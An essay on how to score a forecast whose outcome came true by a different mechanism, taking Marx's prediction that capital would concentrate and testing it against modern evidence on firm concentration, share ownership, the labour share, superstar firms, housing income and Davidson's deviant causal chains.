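# Scoring a forecast with the right outcome but the wrong mechanism

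## The forecast that capital would concentrate

In 1867 Karl Marx forecast in the first volume of *Capital* that the capital of industrial countries would gather in fewer and fewer hands. Much of the present economy looks as he said it would. The largest 1 percent of American corporations held about 70 percent of all corporate assets in the 1930s and hold 98 percent now, according to the finance professor Yueran Ma in Chicago Booth's *What Adam Smith Didn’t Foresee About Capitalism*. Marx expected owners to bring this about by reinvesting their profits and driving out smaller rivals. Economists who study recent decades instead attribute much of the concentration to a few unusually productive firms and to expensive housing. It is debatable whether such firms are a modern form of what Marx described, but house prices play no part in the process he set out. It is not obvious how much credit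 a forecaster deserves for predicting the right outcome for the wrong reason.

A forecast's outcome is what the forecaster expects to happen, described without its causes. Its mechanism is the causal process that the forecaster expects to produce that outcome. For example, an engineer might predict that a bridge will close within a year because its cables are rusting. If the city closes it within the year because a barge rammed a pier, the engineer predicted the right outcome but the wrong mechanism.

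"Concentration" can refer to production, meaning the largest firms' share of assets or sales, or to ownership, meaning the richest households' share of wealth. Production can become more concentrated while ownership spreads. In John D. Rockefeller's day the two went together, because each giant company typically had a rich family as a major owner. Today the largest shareholders of the largest American firms are mostly investment funds that invest for huge numbers of people. Ma informally estimates that the wealth of the richest 1 percent of American households would roughly double if they alone owned the top 1 percent of companies.

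The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty counts wages, salaries, bonuses and self-employment earnings as income from labour, and rent, dividends, interest, profits, royalties and capital gains as income from capital. He writes the capital share as α = r × β, where r is the average yearly return on capital and β is the value of a country's capital measured in years of national income. With a return of 5 percent and capital worth six years of income, the capital share is 30 percent, which is within the historical range of 20 to 40 percent that the economist Trammell gives for the developed world in *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

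Concentrated ownership of capital affects income inequality more when the capital share of income is larger. Two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, as Trammell points out, but this has almost no effect on income inequality because carrots bring in so little of the nation's income.

### Accumulation

In *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation*, the twenty-fifth chapter of the volume, Marx distinguished two processes that make individual capitals larger. He called one of them accumulation. A capitalist spends money on machines, buildings and materials, which Marx called constant capital, and on wages, which he called variable capital. In his theory, workers add more value than they are paid in wages, and the owner keeps the difference, the surplus-value. The owner consumes part of it and reinvests the rest. Marx wrote that "every accumulation becomes the means of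 new accumulation", since the larger capital yields a larger surplus the next year, and the owner again reinvests some of it.

Growth also changes how a business spends its capital. A larger business can use more machinery and a finer division of labour, so each worker processes more material in a day and wages become a smaller share of total spending. Marx supposed that wages had made up half of the capital in spinning at the start of the eighteenth century and an eighth in his own time. Higher productivity brings a larger surplus, which pays for still more machinery.

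Marx explained why accumulation alone does not put capital into fewer hands. Through accumulation, individual capitals can grow only as far as the growth of society's total wealth allows. Each industry remains divided among many competing owners. Families split their fortunes among heirs, parts of old capitals break away to form new ones, and the number of capitalists rises. Marx called this growth of individual capitals "concentration" and described it as "identical with accumulation". The term can confuse modern readers because he did not use it to mean the share held by the largest firms or the richest households.

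### Centralisation

Capital moves into fewer hands through centralisation, Marx's term for the merging of existing capitals. He described it as "expropriation of capitalist by capitalist". One capital grows by taking what other owners lose, so centralisation does not require total wealth to grow and can go much further and faster than accumulation.

Competition is one of its two levers. Firms compete by selling cheaply, and how cheaply they can sell depends on how productive their workers are, which depends in turn on the scale of production, so "the larger capitals beat the smaller". Meanwhile, the minimum sum needed to run a normal business keeps rising. Owners who cannot raise it crowd into trades that large-scale industry has not yet taken over, where many small firms compete most fiercely. Many of them fail, and their capital partly passes to the winners and partly vanishes.

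The other lever is credit, which Marx described as beginning modestly by drawing the small sums scattered across society into the hands of individual or associated capitalists. Firms that can borrow heavily can then build on a large scale and undersell those that cannot. A strong firm may take over its weaker rivals, or several owners may combine their capital in a joint-stock company, which pools the money of many shareholders. Marx thought the economic effect was the same either way. He wrote that the world would still be without railways if it had had to wait for a few individual fortunes to grow large enough to build one, whereas joint-stock companies managed it almost at once.

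He also said that the process, if nothing stopped it, would reach its limit in an industry when all the capital there had fused into one, and in a society when its entire capital lay in the hands of "either a single capitalist or a single capitalist company". The possibility of a single company matters for checking the forecast, because such a company could have a million shareholders. A society could then reach Marx's limit for production without reaching any such limit for ownership. Ma reads Marx as more or less assuming that rich individuals and families would go on owning the large firms.

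Marx discussed centralisation only briefly despite its importance, writing that its laws "cannot be developed here" and offering "a brief hint at a few facts". He also did not always separate it from accumulation. He argued that merged capitals reinvest their profits as others do, only faster, and added that when he spoke of the progress of accumulation he tacitly included the effects of centralisation. A critic who tests only the claim about reinvested profits is therefore testing half of his mechanism, and arguably the less important half.

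### What he expected for owners and workers

Marx expected the class of owners to shrink. In *Historical Tendency of Capitalist Accumulation*, a short chapter near the end of the same volume, he wrote that "one capitalist always kills many". He foresaw a "constantly diminishing number of the magnates of capital", who would keep all the advantages of large-scale production for themselves.

Marx based his expectations for workers on the demand for labour. In his account, this demand depends on the part of capital spent on wages, which grows more slowly than total capital. He gave the example of a capital of £6,000, half of which goes on wages. If the capital triples to £18,000 while the wage share falls to a fifth, the money for wages rises by only 20 percent, from £3,000 to £3,600. Machinery also keeps putting people out of work. They form what Marx called the industrial reserve army, a pool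 of unemployed and half-employed people whom employers can hire when trade is brisk. Competition from this pool holds down the wages of those in work and makes them accept longer hours, which leaves fewer jobs for the rest.

Marx concluded that as capital accumulates the worker's lot must grow worse, "be his payment high or low". This is a different claim from the one that wages must fall. He allowed that rapid accumulation could outrun the supply of workers and push wages up, as he noted it had in fifteenth-century England. But he held that such rises limit themselves, because higher wages weaken the motive to invest, accumulation slows and the upward pressure on wages eases. Employers can also mechanise. Between 1849 and 1859, when war, railways and factories drew labourers off the land, weekly farm wages in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings to eight. The farmers brought in more machines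 and soon had more labourers than they needed again. A wage series alone cannot refute Marx's claim, because by the worker's lot he meant insecurity, overwork and subjection as well as pay.

The chapter also does not forecast the labour share in the modern sense. Marx argued that wages would shrink as a share of the capitalist's outlay, whereas the labour share is wages as a share of income, and the two can move separately. Suppose an owner spends £50 on materials and £50 on wages and makes a surplus of £50. The workers receive half of the £100 of new income. If the owner later spends £80 on materials and £20 on wages and makes a surplus of £20, wages have fallen from a half to a fifth of the outlay, but the workers still receive half of the new income, £20 out of £40. The labour share does fall if the surplus grows faster than wages. Marx's claim that every method of raising productivity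 is also a method of raising the surplus suggests that this would happen, but he put no figure on it.

Marx's forecast ends in revolution. The same factories that impoverish the workers also bring them together, discipline them and organise them. Eventually the monopoly of capital holds production back, and the many take capital from the few who own it: "The expropriators are expropriated." Marx said this last step would come with "the inexorability of a law of Nature", and he expected it to be quicker and less violent than the original dispossession of peasants and craftsmen.

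### What he left open

Despite that certainty, Marx gave not even a rough date for any of this. He attached no probability to it or to the alternatives, and he named no measure. The closest he came was the diminishing number of magnates, but he did not say how rich a magnate had to be or in which country to count them. The count would be hard to interpret anyway, because by his own account accumulation increases the number of capitalists while centralisation reduces it. He judged the pull towards centralisation "stronger than ever before" but cited no statistics on the balance between the two. Good figures were scarce, and the first yearly series of national income date from between the world wars. Piketty nevertheless thinks that Marx did not use all the data available to him.

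Marx also qualified his claim that the reserve army and the misery of the poor grow with wealth. He called this the absolute general law of capitalist accumulation, but added that "like all other laws it is modified in its working by many circumstances". He declined to analyse those circumstances. A defender can appeal to them whenever the facts don't fit the law, and Marx set no limit in the chapter on how large a discrepancy they can explain away.

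### Piketty's restatement

Nearly a century and a half later Piketty, a French economist, gave the forecast a different mechanism. His book, published in French in 2013 and in English a year later, compares r, the return on capital, with g, the growth rate of the economy. When r is well above g, a family with inherited wealth can spend part of its capital income, reinvest the rest and still have its fortune grow faster than the economy. Piketty (2015) calculates in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that if r is 5 percent and g is 1 percent, a family that reinvests a fifth of its capital income keeps pace with the economy, and one that reinvests more increases its share of total wealth. The rich may also save a larger part of their income than others do, and large fortunes often earn higher returns than small ones. Wealth then concentrates unless shocks or taxes prevent it. The wars,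 inflation and nationalisations of 1914 to 1945 were such shocks, and as a remedy Piketty proposes a progressive global tax on capital. Taxes lower r directly, because Piketty and Zucman define it as the return after tax.

Piketty's forecast is about concentration of ownership, and it covers houses and land as well as factories. Marx's capitalists grow large by beating their competitors, but Piketty's wealthy families can grow richer relative to everyone else even while the firms they own stay small and numerous. The forecast does not depend on a failure of competition. Piketty remarks that the more perfect the capital market, the more likely r is to exceed g.

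The two men also disagreed about profits. The third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels assembled from Marx's manuscripts after Marx's death, argues in Part III that the rate of profit tends to fall as accumulation proceeds. In Marx's account, this fall hastens centralisation by driving out smaller capitalists and discouraging new ones. By contrast, a low return on capital (r) would weaken Piketty's mechanism.

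The two accounts also differ in where the process ends. Marx's continues until there is a single owner or a revolution. In Piketty's models, wealth inequality settles at a finite level because some heirs squander their money, some investments fail, and large families divide their estates. That level is very sensitive to the gap between the two rates. In one simple simulation, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the richest 1 percent's share of all wealth from perhaps 20–30 percent to 50–60 percent. Trammell's summary, in which inequality tends to increase "indefinitely" until some shock resets it, is therefore stronger than Piketty's own claim. Piketty (2015), in *Putting Distribution Back at the Center of Economics*, calls that version a common simplification of his book.

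Piketty explains the contrast by saying that Marx implicitly assumed zero long-run productivity growth. This is hard to reconcile with chapter 25, where the argument relies throughout on rising productivity. Piketty also makes the fairer criticism that Marx did not see productivity growth as a counterweight to the concentration of wealth.

*The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2014) places Marx and Piketty in a single tradition of deriving the future of inequality from general laws. The description fits Marx better. Piketty warns against economic determinism, treats divergence as one of several possible futures and makes the result depend on what governments do. Unlike Marx, he also supplies measures that anyone can follow from year to year, such as the share of wealth that the richest tenth own and the ratio of capital to national income. He thought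 it likely that r would again be well above g in the twenty-first century, but did not say how likely.

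## What came true and what caused it

### The largest firms

Marx did not say how to measure the concentration of capital, but economists can now measure it with American tax records. In 1918 the Internal Revenue Service began publishing tables that sort the country's corporations into size bands and give the number of companies in each band, their combined profits and, in later years, their combined assets and sales. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised these tables and estimated the share of each total that belonged to the largest companies. The tables do not identify individual firms, so the economists used a Pareto curve, a standard description of distributions in which a few members are very large, to estimate where inside a band the top 1 percent begins. Adding up the top bands without the curve gave almost the same series.

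The largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018, while the share held by the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 percent to 88 percent. Sales are less concentrated than assets, but the top 1 percent's share of sales also rose, from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018. Medium-sized companies lost most of the share that the largest gained, since the smaller half of corporations never held much.

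Industries concentrated at different times. In manufacturing, the top 1 percent's share of assets averaged 67 percent in the 1930s, 85 percent in the 1970s and 95 percent in the 2010s. Services concentrated later and faster, from 46 percent in the 1930s to 57 percent in the 1970s and 87 percent in the 2010s. Farming has concentrated much less, and its top 1 percent still held under half of assets in the 2010s.

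One weakness of the measure is that the top 1 percent's share can rise without any large firm growing. If many tiny firms register, the top 1 percent includes more companies. The number of corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 percent grew from about 4,600 companies to 58,000. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by measuring the top 1 percent against the top 10 percent only, which tiny firms hardly affect, and found nearly the same trend. Older records for a fixed number of firms also show a rise. The 100 largest manufacturers held around 20 percent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50 percent by the 1970s.

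These figures describe the whole economy or a whole industry, so they are a poor measure of how much choice a customer has. When a supermarket chain opens shops in new towns, its share of the national economy grows, but shoppers in each of those towns have one more chain to choose from. Kwon and colleagues therefore make no claim about market power.

The trend extends beyond America. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) collects official statistics from other market economies in Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania. In most countries with sales data, the top 1 percent of firms increased their share of all sales from around half in the 1950s and 1960s to between 70 and 80 percent by the 2010s, according to *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), a summary by the NBER, which circulated the study.

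The 1 percent of firms with the most employees, by contrast, had about half of all workers throughout the twentieth century. In retail and wholesale trade, however, employment concentrated almost as much as sales. Ma and colleagues suggest that large manufacturers expanded by automating, while shops had less work that machines could take over. Chicago Booth's *The Market Power of 'Superstar' Companies Is Growing* reports that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had combined revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees in 1990, while Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft had revenues of $559 billion and 660,500 employees in 2016.

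This is a mixed result for Marx. He expected a growing business to spend more on machinery relative to wages, and if Ma and colleagues are right about automation, large manufacturers did this. He also expected big factories to prepare the revolution by bringing workers together, but the largest employers' share of the workforce has not grown over the past century.

Ma notes in her Chicago Booth essay that only one of the ten largest American firms of 1990 was still among the ten largest in 2025. She guesses that the procedures that let a company grow large also make it rigid, so it adapts badly to anything new. If each year's profits reliably funded a larger lead the next year, the same firms should have stayed in front for longer.

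### Why large firms grew

In a working-paper version of *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) found most support for economies of scale as the cause, meaning that the cost per unit falls as a firm produces more. Industries tended to concentrate when they put more of their investment into research and information technology. This spending is mostly up front and adds little to the cost of each further sale, so large firms gain more from it than small ones. The restaurant industry, for example, began to concentrate around the 1960s, when the big chains emerged.

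Large firms might report their research spending more fully than small firms do, which would produce the same correlation. The economists also looked at breakthrough patents and found that concentration rose with those too. The industries that concentrated most also increased their output most, which one would not expect if the large firms had mainly been restricting supply to raise prices.

Foreign trade doesn't explain the rise in concentration well, because the dates fit poorly. American trade did not expand much relative to the economy until about the 1970s, and most of the rise in manufacturing concentration had happened by then. Services, which are traded less across borders, became more concentrated during globalisation. Antitrust policy doesn't explain the whole century's rise well either. Concentration rose under both strict and lax enforcement, and it was not significantly related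 to the number of cases the Department of Justice brought or to the budget of its antitrust division.

All this evidence is correlational, and the version published in 2024 leaves it out. That version lists technology alongside regulation, demographics and low interest rates as explanations that other economists have proposed. Still, the concentration spans a century, which counts against any explanation that begins in 1980.

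Marx described something close to economies of scale when he wrote about competition. Kwon and colleagues name him and the economist Alfred Marshall as early writers who expected technology to concentrate production in this way. The tax tables are less helpful on the rest of centralisation because they do not follow individual firms, so they cannot show how much of the growth came from buying rivals and how much from winning customers.

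### Who owns the firms

Marx expected the owners of capital to become fewer as firms grew. In the United States, private ownership has survived, but the number of shareholders in large firms has risen. Ma attributes this rise to the development of capital markets.

It is harder to say how much this spreading reduced inequality. Ma estimates informally that without it the richest 1 percent of households would have about twice as much wealth, and she describes her assumptions only as reasonable. Her estimate compares the present with an extreme case in which those households own the top 1 percent of companies outright. The rich families of Rockefeller's day were major owners of the giant companies but not always the only ones, so the change since then is probably smaller than her comparison suggests.

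Share ownership also remains very unequal. Trammell reports that 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, though the proportion has been falling. He puts the Gini coefficient of share ownership at well over 0.9, on a scale where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. The coefficient for all wealth is 0.75. Some of the spread of share ownership may be reversing. Private companies, which most small savers cannot buy into, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

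A defender of Marx could reply that a few fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, now hold large stakes in most big companies and together resemble his single capitalist company. Kwon and colleagues considered this possibility, but they note that index funds became prominent only recently and that researchers have not found strong evidence that companies with the same large shareholders coordinate their production.

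The evidence on ownership is weaker than the evidence on production. Economists dispute how the wealth shares of the very rich have moved, and wars and taxes changed those shares so much in the twentieth century that they are a poor guide to the effect of accumulation alone.

### The capital share

The labour share of income has fallen in most rich countries, so the capital share has risen. Between 1990 and 2009, the labour share fell in 26 of the 30 developed economies for which the OECD had data. The median fell from 66.1 percent to 61.7 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *digging into capital and labor income shares* (2015).

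The size of the rise in the capital share depends on the measure and the starting date. The gross capital share includes the money owners must spend to replace worn-out or obsolete equipment, and the net share excludes it. A business that runs on short-lived software can have a high gross share even though its owners keep little, because they must keep paying programmers to replace the software. The net share is the better guide to inequality because it counts only what owners can spend without running down their capital.

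*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) uses national accounts to track the net capital share in the G7, seven large rich economies, from 1948 to 2010. The share fell until the mid-1970s, then rose back to about its early postwar level or slightly higher. The rise is therefore dramatic when measured from 1975 but modest when measured from 1950.

Rognlie then separated housing from all other capital. On average across the countries, housing's part of the net capital share grew from roughly 3 percentage points in 1950 to nearly 10 in 2010. The part from all other capital fell steeply in the 1970s and only partly recovered. His figures for the three countries with data from the 1950s follow, in percent of private income.

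| Country | Housing, 1950s | Housing, 2000s | Other capital, 1950s | Other capital, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.3 | 8.2 | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| France | 3.6 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 18.0 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 | 7.3 | 27.2 | 23.4 |

The pattern does not hold everywhere. In Canada the share of capital outside housing rose from 22.5 percent in the 1960s to 27.2 percent in the 2000s, while in Japan it fell from 31.2 to 20.1 percent.

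These movements had little effect on pay over the long run. Rognlie calculated that the change in the corporate capital share between 1948 and 2010 changed annual pay growth by about 0.03 percentage points, far less than economic growth contributed. The effect was larger over shorter periods. The rapid rise in the capital share between 1975 and 1988 cut annual growth in corporate pay by slightly more than half a percentage point.

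The long rise in income from housing therefore needs explaining, and so does the recovery of the capital share in the rest of the economy since the 1970s, which accounts for much of the recent fall in the labour share.

### Superstar firms

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, attribute the recent fall in the labour share to sales moving from other firms to superstar firms. These are highly productive companies that take a large part of their industry's sales and spend a small part of their revenue on wages.

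In the model, a firm's labour share equals the weight of labour in production divided by the firm's markup, which is its price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If the weight of labour is 0.7, a firm that sells at that cost has a labour share of 70 percent, and a firm with a markup of 1.4 has one of 50 percent. The most productive firms have such low costs that they can charge less than their rivals and still have a higher markup.

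Customers then shift towards the more productive firms, perhaps because online search makes prices easier to compare or because foreign trade widens the choice. If two firms with labour shares of 70 and 50 percent are the same size, the industry's labour share is 60 percent. If the more productive firm, the one with the 50 percent share, grows to four-fifths of the industry, the industry's labour share falls to 54 percent, although neither firm has changed the share it pays to its workers.

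Autor and colleagues tested this with records of American firms from the Economic Census, mostly for 1982 to 2012. In manufacturing, payroll fell by about 16 percentage points as a share of value added, which is what firms earn after paying for materials and other inputs. Business shifting towards surviving firms with low labour shares accounted for 13 points of the fall, and a lower labour share at the average surviving firm accounted for 3. Firms that closed tended to have high labour shares, which lowered the total by 5 points, but new firms also tended to have high labour shares, which raised it by the same amount.

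Counting benefits such as health insurance as well as wages made the result even clearer. Labour's share fell by 18.5 points, but by only a quarter of a point at the average surviving firm.

The labour share also fell more in industries where sales became more concentrated. In manufacturing, a rise of 10 percentage points over five years in the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added. Concentration of employment had no such relationship with the labour share, which is consistent with leading firms selling a great deal with few workers.

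The evidence is weaker outside manufacturing, where most Americans work. The census has no value-added figures for firms there, so Autor and colleagues used payroll as a share of sales. Shifts in sales between surviving firms lowered that ratio in all six sectors they studied. But the overall ratio barely changed in wholesale trade, and it rose in finance and services, partly because the average surviving firm spent a larger share of its sales on payroll. Superstar firms may have held the labour share down in these sectors, but the large measured fall is in manufacturing.

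Some economists think large firms won because competition weakened. Oxford Analytica's *More concentration, less dynamism may dampen US growth* summarises the case made by a group at New York University. The group argues that rising concentration and profits are peculiar to the United States, so technology, which is available everywhere, cannot explain them, and business lobbying and lax competition policy are more likely causes. Autor and colleagues answer that they see similar trends in Europe, where regulators have acted more aggressively, and that productivity and innovation grew faster in the American industries that became more concentrated.

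The data that Ma and colleagues have since assembled support this answer, because they show that sales also became more concentrated in Germany, France and Switzerland. But they do not settle the dispute, because they measure firms' shares of the whole economy or of broad industries, while the argument about competition concerns prices and profits in particular markets. Autor and colleagues themselves accept that weak antitrust enforcement may matter in some industries, such as healthcare.

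In the superstar account, as in Marx's, the cheaper producer takes business from its rivals, but the advantage has a different source. Marx's winners are more productive because they have more capital, while in the model of Autor and colleagues a firm draws its productivity by chance when it enters the industry, and grows large if the draw is high. The difference is smaller in practice. Autor and colleagues mention Walmart, which spent heavily on technology to track its supplies and stock, an investment that smaller competitors arguably could not have made. Walmart's size and productivity reinforced each other, as Marx would have expected.

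### Expensive housing

Rognlie attributes the rise in housing income to scarcity. Homes have become more expensive to build and land for them harder to find, so there is less housing than there would otherwise have been. People need somewhere to live and do not cut back much when the price rises, so rents rise by a larger percentage than the quantity of housing falls, and total income from housing grows. If there are 10 percent fewer homes and rent per home is 20 percent higher, total rent is 8 percent higher.

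Marx and Piketty both argue that owners receive more because they have added to their capital. Rognlie argues almost the reverse, that the owners of housing receive more because there is too little of it. His model also implies that extra saving would lower housing's part of the capital share, because saving drives down the return on capital and homes earn that return with little labour.

Rognlie attributes more of the increase in American housing income to buildings than to land, so land's role is smaller than talk of scarce land suggests. This is partly because much of the return on land comes from rising prices, and national accounts don't count those gains as income. Income from land under farms, offices and factories fell from roughly 10 percent of private income to about 2.5 percent, so the total contribution of land probably fell.

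Much of the housing income never changes hands, which is the main difficulty with the figures. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves, and statisticians have to estimate that rent. Part of that rent is really a return on the owners' own work on their homes. Where rent control keeps rents down, estimates based on those rents will be too low, and relaxing the control later will look like a surge in capital income. Rognlie accepts these objections to the level of housing income but doubts that they explain why it more than tripled. Home ownership, for instance, did not grow nearly enough to account for the increase.

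Housing does not explain everything, either. Autor and colleagues use records of firms, which leave out households and the rent they notionally pay themselves, and still find a falling labour share. The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. Autor and colleagues begin in 1982, when the capital share outside housing was still low, and measure labour costs as a share of income before depreciation. Rognlie begins in 1948 and subtracts depreciation. He also says that housing does not explain the fall and rise of the capital share in the corporate sector.

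A rise in housing income also divides society differently from a rise in profits. It favours owners over tenants, and because home ownership is fairly widespread, many of the owners are workers.

### Did accumulation raise the capital share?

Marx's capitalists and Piketty's wealthy families both add to the stock of capital by reinvesting. Whether this raises the capital share depends on how quickly the return falls as capital becomes more plentiful. In Trammell's example, a worker with two hands gets less use from a third hammer than from the first two. If the return falls faster than the stock grows, owners as a group end up with a smaller share of income. The economist Robert Solow calls the speed of this fall a fundamental question in his comment on Rognlie's paper (Solow 2015).

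The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily capital can replace labour. If it is constant and capital earns what it adds to production, the relationship is

capital share = a(K/Y)^((s−1)/s)

where K is the value of the capital stock, Y is yearly income and a is a constant. K/Y is the same ratio that Piketty calls β. The formula follows from the fact that a 1 percent rise in K/Y lowers the return on capital by about 1/s percent. The capital share is the return multiplied by K/Y, so it changes by about 1 − 1/s percent, which is the exponent in the formula. The share rises with K/Y if s is above one, stays the same if s is exactly one, and falls if s is below one.

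In the earlier example, capital is worth six years of income and earns a 5 percent return, so the capital share is 30 percent of income. If capital grows to nine years of income and s is 1.5, the return falls to about 3.8 percent and the capital share rises to about 34 percent. If s is instead 0.6, the return falls to about 2.5 percent and the capital share falls to about 23 percent.

Most estimates put s below one. Trammell cites Knoblach and co-authors' review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies dated 1961 to 2017. The review found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Trammell adds that studies of individual firms and industries agree, and that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Autor and colleagues also read the literature as mostly supporting a value below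 one, but they note a prominent exception by Karabarbounis and Neiman and warn that s is hard to estimate precisely.

The elasticity s also has a gross and a net version. Extra capital brings extra depreciation, which reduces what owners keep, so the net elasticity is always lower than the gross one. Piketty's argument is about net income, so it holds only if the net elasticity is above one. As Rognlie points out, the gross elasticity, which many studies estimate, would then have to be higher still.

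Piketty's evidence for a high elasticity comes from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since. If s were below one, the capital share should have been unusually high in those years, but it was unusually low. Trammell offers several replies. Governments regulated capital heavily at the time, which could have depressed its income. Consumers may have shifted towards goods that take less capital to produce. The elasticity may also vary, so that a country short of capital can add a lot of it before the return falls much. Trammell also cites Rognlie's finding that, without housing and with proper allowance for depreciation and the prices of capital goods, the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions in both countries.

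Trammell also argues that if the elasticity were high, the rough constancy of the capital share over centuries would be a coincidence. This argument is less convincing, because by his own account the share has ranged from 20 to 40 percent.

One can also test accumulation without estimating s. If owners receive more because they have more capital, the value of capital should have risen relative to income when the capital share rose. Rognlie checked this for American corporations from 1948 to 2013. He assumed a constant return of about 11 percent before tax on equipment, buildings and land, and treated the remaining capital income as pure profit, meaning income beyond the normal cost of using the capital. Pure profit accounted for nearly all of the fall and rise in the corporate capital share. The contribution of equipment moved in the opposite direction, growing in the 1970s and 1980s and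 shrinking later.

Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, reached a similar result by measuring the cost of capital directly. As labour's share of income fell, pure profits rose to replace it, while the share that covered the cost of capital did not rise. This is consistent with both superstar firms with high markups and weaker competition.

Both calculations depend on the return that investors require, which nobody observes, and any error in estimating it carries over into the figure for profits. Rognlie also tried a version in which the return changes over time, and inferred it from the gap between companies' market value and the value of their assets. This made pure profits still more important in recent decades, but he was unsure how literally to take the result, since share prices may have risen for other reasons.

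The evidence is therefore fairly strong that accumulation did not cause the recent rise in the capital share. The evidence against the rest of what Marx and Piketty expected is weaker. A firm can outgrow its rivals by reinvesting its profits even if capital as a whole earns a smaller share, so a low elasticity does not contradict Marx on the size of firms. A family that reinvests more than others can also increase its share of all wealth while the capital share falls, though this would be harder because accumulation would also lower the return on its fortune. Rognlie argues that the gap between r and g would widen as capital accumulates only if the elasticity were even higher than a rising capital share requires.

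The table lists each part of the forecast with the cause that the evidence best supports. The first four rows and the last two come from Marx, and Piketty shares the expectations about wealth and the capital share.

| Part of the forecast | Did it happen? | Best-supported mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The largest firms hold a growing share of production | Yes. The top 1 percent of American corporations went from 70 to 97 percent of assets. | Economies of scale and the movement of sales to more productive firms. The part that mergers played is unclear. |
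| Production ends up in a single company | No. The top 1 percent still included about 58,000 American companies in 2010, and the leading firms change. | Rigid large firms lose ground to newer ones, on Ma's hypothesis. |
| The owners of capital become fewer | No, if every shareholder counts as an owner. Marx did not say how rich a magnate had to be. | Capital markets and investment funds spread shareholding. |
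| Workers are brought together in ever larger firms | Mostly no. The largest employers' share of workers stayed near half, except in retail and wholesale trade. | Automation let large manufacturers grow without a matching rise in employment. |
| Wealth gathers in the hands of the richest households | Uncertain. Share ownership has spread but remains very unequal. | Disputed. Wars and taxes obscure the effect of accumulation. |
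| The capital share rises | Yes since the 1970s. Over the whole period from 1948 to 2010, the average rise in the G7 came entirely from housing. | Scarce and expensive housing, and higher pure profits elsewhere, probably with help from superstar firms. |
| The worker's lot grows worse | Not in pay. Pay figures do not measure the insecurity and subjection that Marx also meant. | Economic growth raised pay, and changes in the corporate capital share barely affected it over the long run. |
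| Workers take capital from its owners | Not in the G7 countries. | None. Private ownership continued. |

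## When a mechanism counts as wrong

Whether Marx named the right mechanism depends on how specifically we describe it, and his chapter on accumulation provides a basis for both a broad and a narrow description. The broad one, that big capital beats small, fits the superstar firms that took sales from less productive rivals. The narrow one, that reinvested profits enlarge each capital, does not fit, because firms in Autor and colleagues' model grow large after being randomly assigned high productivity.

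Asking whether a forecast's mechanism was right is pointless if the mechanism is described too broadly or too narrowly. In Marx's case, "competition changes who owns capital" covers almost everything that has happened to business since 1867, while a description that includes the spinning mills and farm wages of his day fits nothing that happened after his death.

A defender who describes a mechanism after the event can loosen the description until it fits, so that no mechanism ever counts as wrong. This is much harder if the scorer takes the description from the original text before looking at the result, and then keeps to it. The text usually shows which details matter, because authors explain a process by contrasting it with others. Marx contrasted centralisation with accumulation, and argued that larger capitals win because scale makes their workers more productive. A fair description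 keeps the contrast and the reason, and drops the spinning mills, which were an illustration.

It also helps to name a process that the description rules out. Kwon and colleagues mention random growth, in which some firms become much larger than others by chance alone. They did not pursue it, partly because chance does not easily explain why some industries concentrate more than others. If random growth fits a description of Marx's mechanism, the description is too loose.

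Anyone writing the description for a forecast as old as Marx's already knows the result. One person could write it from the text and another could compare it with the data, but the first would still know about companies such as Amazon.

### Davidson's climber

Philosophers of action have a similar problem. In an essay first published in 1973 and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Donald Davidson (2001) imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His wish caused the result he wanted, but he did not drop the other man intentionally, because he never chose to let go.

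Davidson takes another case from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Davidson concludes that the causal chain "must follow the right sort of route", and he despairs of saying in general what that route is. David Armstrong had suggested that the chain must roughly match the steps in the agent's reasoning, in which the gun fires and the bullet flies and kills. Davidson is not sure whether this can deal with the pigs, and he thinks it cannot deal with the climber, whose chain goes wrong between the wish and the movement of his hands.

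Forecasts are easier to judge in this respect. A forecast does not usually cause its outcome, so nobody has to explain how a belief turns into a movement. (Marx's forecast of revolution may be an exception, since some of his readers tried to carry it out.) One can compare the steps in the forecast with the steps that occurred, as Armstrong suggested.

Keil argues in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that such comparisons are difficult because hardly anything happens exactly as planned, and plans leave details unspecified, as novels do. If Flaubert does not say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no answer. Similarly, the gunman's plan included nothing about pigs, so strictly speaking the pigs did not contradict it. Keil concludes that an agent can tell only afterwards which courses of events he did not mean. If the same is true of forecasts, a description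 fixed in advance cannot settle every case.

Keil adopts a test from the philosopher Christoph Lumer and asks whether the agent would have acted differently if he had known about the complication. A footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper on its way into the net would have taken the same shot anyway, so he scored intentionally. For a forecast, one can ask whether the forecaster would have had to change his argument if he had known what would happen. Marx could have learned about computerised stock control without changing his account of competition, but he would have had to change a good deal if he had learned that income from scarce housing would drive up the capital share.

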